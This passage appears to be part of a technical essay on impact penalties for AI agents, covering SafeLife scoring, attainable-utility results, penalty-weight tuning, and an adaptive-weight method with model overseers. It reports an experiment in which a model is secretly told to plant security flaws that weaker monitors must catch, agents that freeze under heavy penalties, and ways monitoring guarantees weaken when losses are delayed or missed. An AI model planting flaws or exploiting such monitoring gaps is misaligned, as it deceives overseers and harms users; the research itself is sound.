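Armstrong and Levinstein also want to compare probabilities instead of single histories. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung the result. Nobody could have predicted beforehand that apricots would help Alice.

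One of their penalties is

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

$X$ is the event that the AI was switched on, $\neg X$ is the event that it wasn't, and $V_w$ is the list of values that the variables take in world $w$. Taken literally, this formula can become less sensitive as the designer adds variables. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no without the AI. Every combination has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI forces one variable to be "no", half the combinations become impossible and the others become twice as likely, so $R$ is still only about one in a million. Comparing the variables one at a time instead gives a difference of 0.5 for the one that changed.

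Lindner and colleagues recommend probabilities as a direction for research, and knew of no impact penalty that used them this way. On the server, the comparison would take a lot of machine time. If something goes wrong by itself on 10 per cent of nights, and the framework runs 100 forks with the action and 100 without it, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. At 34 minutes each, the 200 runs take over 110 machine-hours for one tool call.

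### Giving both futures the same random events

Krakovna and colleagues argue for comparing specific futures instead. In their example, an agent is in a room where a human knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. They want the agent to leave the human alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90 per cent. They propose giving both futures the same random events, so that the human knocks over the vase in both or in neither.

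The table applies three methods to an agent that does nothing and to a meddling agent, which always stops the human but itself breaks the vase in another 10 per cent of cases. The percentages follow from the example.

| Comparison | Agent that does nothing | Meddling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two futures with separate random events | Differ in 18% of cases | Differ in 18% of cases |
| Probabilities of a broken vase | 10% in both futures | 10% in both futures |
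| Two futures with the same random events | Never differ | Differ in 20% of cases |

Comparing the two simulated futures detects the meddling agent only if both futures use the same random events. This method works badly in the election example, however. If everything except the breakfast stays the same, the breakfast decides who wins, and the agent receives the full penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could arrange shared random events outside simulated environments. On a copied machine, the framework can make some random events the same in both forks by replaying the same recorded requests at the same simulated times and starting each program's random number generator from the same seed. It can also run each fork on a single processor to reduce differences in the order of work. Some randomness will remain, partly because recent Linux kernels can reseed their random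 number generator when a virtual machine resumes from a copy. They do this to prevent two machines from producing the same random numbers, which could lead them to create the same encryption keys.

Fixed seeds also stop helping once the action changes how many random numbers a program uses. If the new job makes the shop's software draw one extra number, every later draw in that fork shifts by one place. Giving each customer request its own seed would avoid this, but the shop would have to write its software that way. The recorded requests are from last night, so they can't show which visitors will come tonight or how the action might change their behavior.

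### How SafeLife scores side effects

SafeLife, the benchmark with the grey, red and green patterns, tests agents in a world that changes by itself. At every step, each cell comes to life, survives or dies depending on its eight neighbours. In some levels, objects called spawners also create yellow cells at random.

In *SafeLife 1.0*, the benchmark scores an agent that has finished after $t$ steps by first running a copy of the starting level for $t$ steps without the agent. It then runs both the agent's level and the copy for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square contains each kind of cell. The score is the smallest total penalty for turning one set of frequencies into the other. Moving a cell by $x$ squares has a penalty of $\tanh(x/5)$, which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five, and adding or removing a cell has a penalty of 1.

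The score thus uses the initial inaction baseline and runs both final states forward, like the end-of-task check for the firewall port. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that this is needed because effects in a changing world can grow for many steps after the episode ends. The averages also separate lasting damage from temporary disturbance. A random yellow pattern soon grows back after an agent walks through it, while some green patterns never recover, even though the two disturbances look similar just after the agent has passed.

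Averaging reduces the noise without removing it. Two runs with no agent still differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of random cells. This difference falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 4,000 steps instead of 1,000. The method also assumes that one long run passes through the same mix of states as many separate runs would. That may be reasonable for a server's processor load, but not for a log that only grows.

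### What attainable utility achieved there

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents in SafeLife with the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{i} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$\lambda$ is the penalty weight ($\beta$ in earlier formulas), and $\varnothing$ is the noop. $Q_i(s,a)$ is a neural network's estimate of the attainable value of auxiliary reward $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now. The penalty therefore compares the action with a single noop and contains no inaction rollout. Only the score calculation simulated the world forward without the agent, and the agent never saw the score.

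The table compares the penalized agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Random yellow cells | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, easy levels | No | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red patterns | No | About 75% | Similar |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | No | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns near spawners | Yes | 39% | 111% |

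The last row is the most relevant, because only those levels change before the agent does anything. There, an agent given a simpler penalty for every difference from the starting state usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. *SafeLife 1.0* explains that new yellow cells cause large penalties soon after the start, and these outweigh the reward.

These results show that a penalty without rollouts can reduce damage that a forward-looking score detects. They are weaker evidence about new situations, because Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. The researchers also left out the levels in which an agent has to choose between walking through fragile green patterns and yellow ones that grow back.

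### Choosing the penalty weight

In the easy building levels, Turner and colleagues also varied the weight that the penalty reached by the end of training:

| Final weight | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

At a weight of 5, the agent stopped moving and so got a perfect safety score. The usual way to find a weight is to start high and reduce it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so one reduction may take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

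Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in their future-task experiments and kept the highest one that still let the agent earn its full reward. This method doesn't require a list of side effects, but the agent has to relearn the task for every weight, so it doesn't suit a task like a database migration, which a company can't repeat eight times on its real server.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent ask its designer when the penalty is high. A framework that sends warnings to a reviewer works this way. It needs a threshold for the penalty instead of a weight on it, and the threshold is just as hard to choose.

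### Calibrating the weight during use

Overman and Bayati adjust the weight while the agent works. At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. One candidate is always a baseline action $a_0$, a cautious default such as doing nothing or handing the decision to someone else. Each of $N$ overseers then gives every candidate a score $q_i(s,a)$, and the penalty is

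$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$. Afterwards it receives a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 for any harm and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

$\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one.

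Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step $t$ is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough for the baseline action to win in every state. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. It assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, that every other candidate has a penalty above zero, and that the system learns the true loss after each step.

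The guarantee covers a long-run average, not individual actions. For an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day, a target of 5 per cent allows an average of 50 harmful calls a day, and one of them could delete the uploads. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a long, a medium and a short attempt at each fix, and the short attempt was the baseline action. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the long attempt. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the attempts after seeing the code change and four random files.

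The last column of the table is a calculation, not part of the experiment. It gives the share of issues that would be solved by choosing at random between the long and short attempts, with just enough long ones to produce the same rate of planted flaws.

| Method | Planted flaws accepted | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short attempt | 0% | 12.0% | |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
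| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the long attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% | |

The method kept close to its targets, but relying on the overseers' judgement solved only one to four more issues out of 300 than choosing at random. Hitting the targets is weak evidence that overseers can recognize flaws, because the weight adjusts in response to the true losses and would correct for poor overseers too.

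The method looks somewhat better in text games with ethical choices. In *Pendragon Rising*, an unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 30 per cent and earned a reward of 435. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate fell to 8.2 per cent and the reward to 332. Mixing the unconstrained agent's results with those of an agent that always took the safest action would give a reward of about 301 at the same violation rate. A language model judged the violations, so the losses were estimates.

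Adjusting the weight helps most when the risk changes. Overman and Bayati built a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent with an adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with a fixed weight, at nearly equal overall rates of harm. In one winter run, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps and visited 19 cells, while the adjustable-weight agent visited 36. The fixed-weight agent also did more harm that winter, 55 compared with 19.

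### Harm after the scored step

The method of Overman and Bayati has no inaction rollout. The overseers score each action when the agent proposes it, without simulating what follows. They can still object to a delayed harm if they recognize it in the proposal. The planted flaws were of this kind, since a security flaw causes no harm until an attacker uses it. A rollout could also serve as one of the overseers, because any number can be a score. For the clean-up job, the score could be the number of uploads left at 02:15.

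Late feedback weakens the guarantee. If every loss becomes known within $D$ steps, the bound increases by $D/(t+1)$. Suppose the agent makes 30 tool calls an hour and the job deletes the uploads after twelve hours, so $D = 360$. The extra term is 36 percentage points after 1,000 calls and falls to 1 point only after 36,000, or 50 days of continuous work. Until the first loss is known, the agent can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times without increasing the weight.

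The framework also has to assign the loss to the action that caused it. If it assigns the loss from the 02:00 deletion to whatever the agent is doing at that time, even the baseline action can receive a loss, which breaks an assumption of the proof. Raising the weight would then make the agent more cautious at 02:00, when it is too late to save the uploads.

Some losses will never reach the controller, because the framework has to stop waiting at some point and count an action as harmless. If it misses a fraction $m$ of all losses, the update rule keeps the observed rate near the target $\alpha$, but the true rate can reach $\alpha/(1-m)$. For example, if the target is 5 per cent and the framework misses 60 per cent of losses, the true rate can reach 12.5 per cent.
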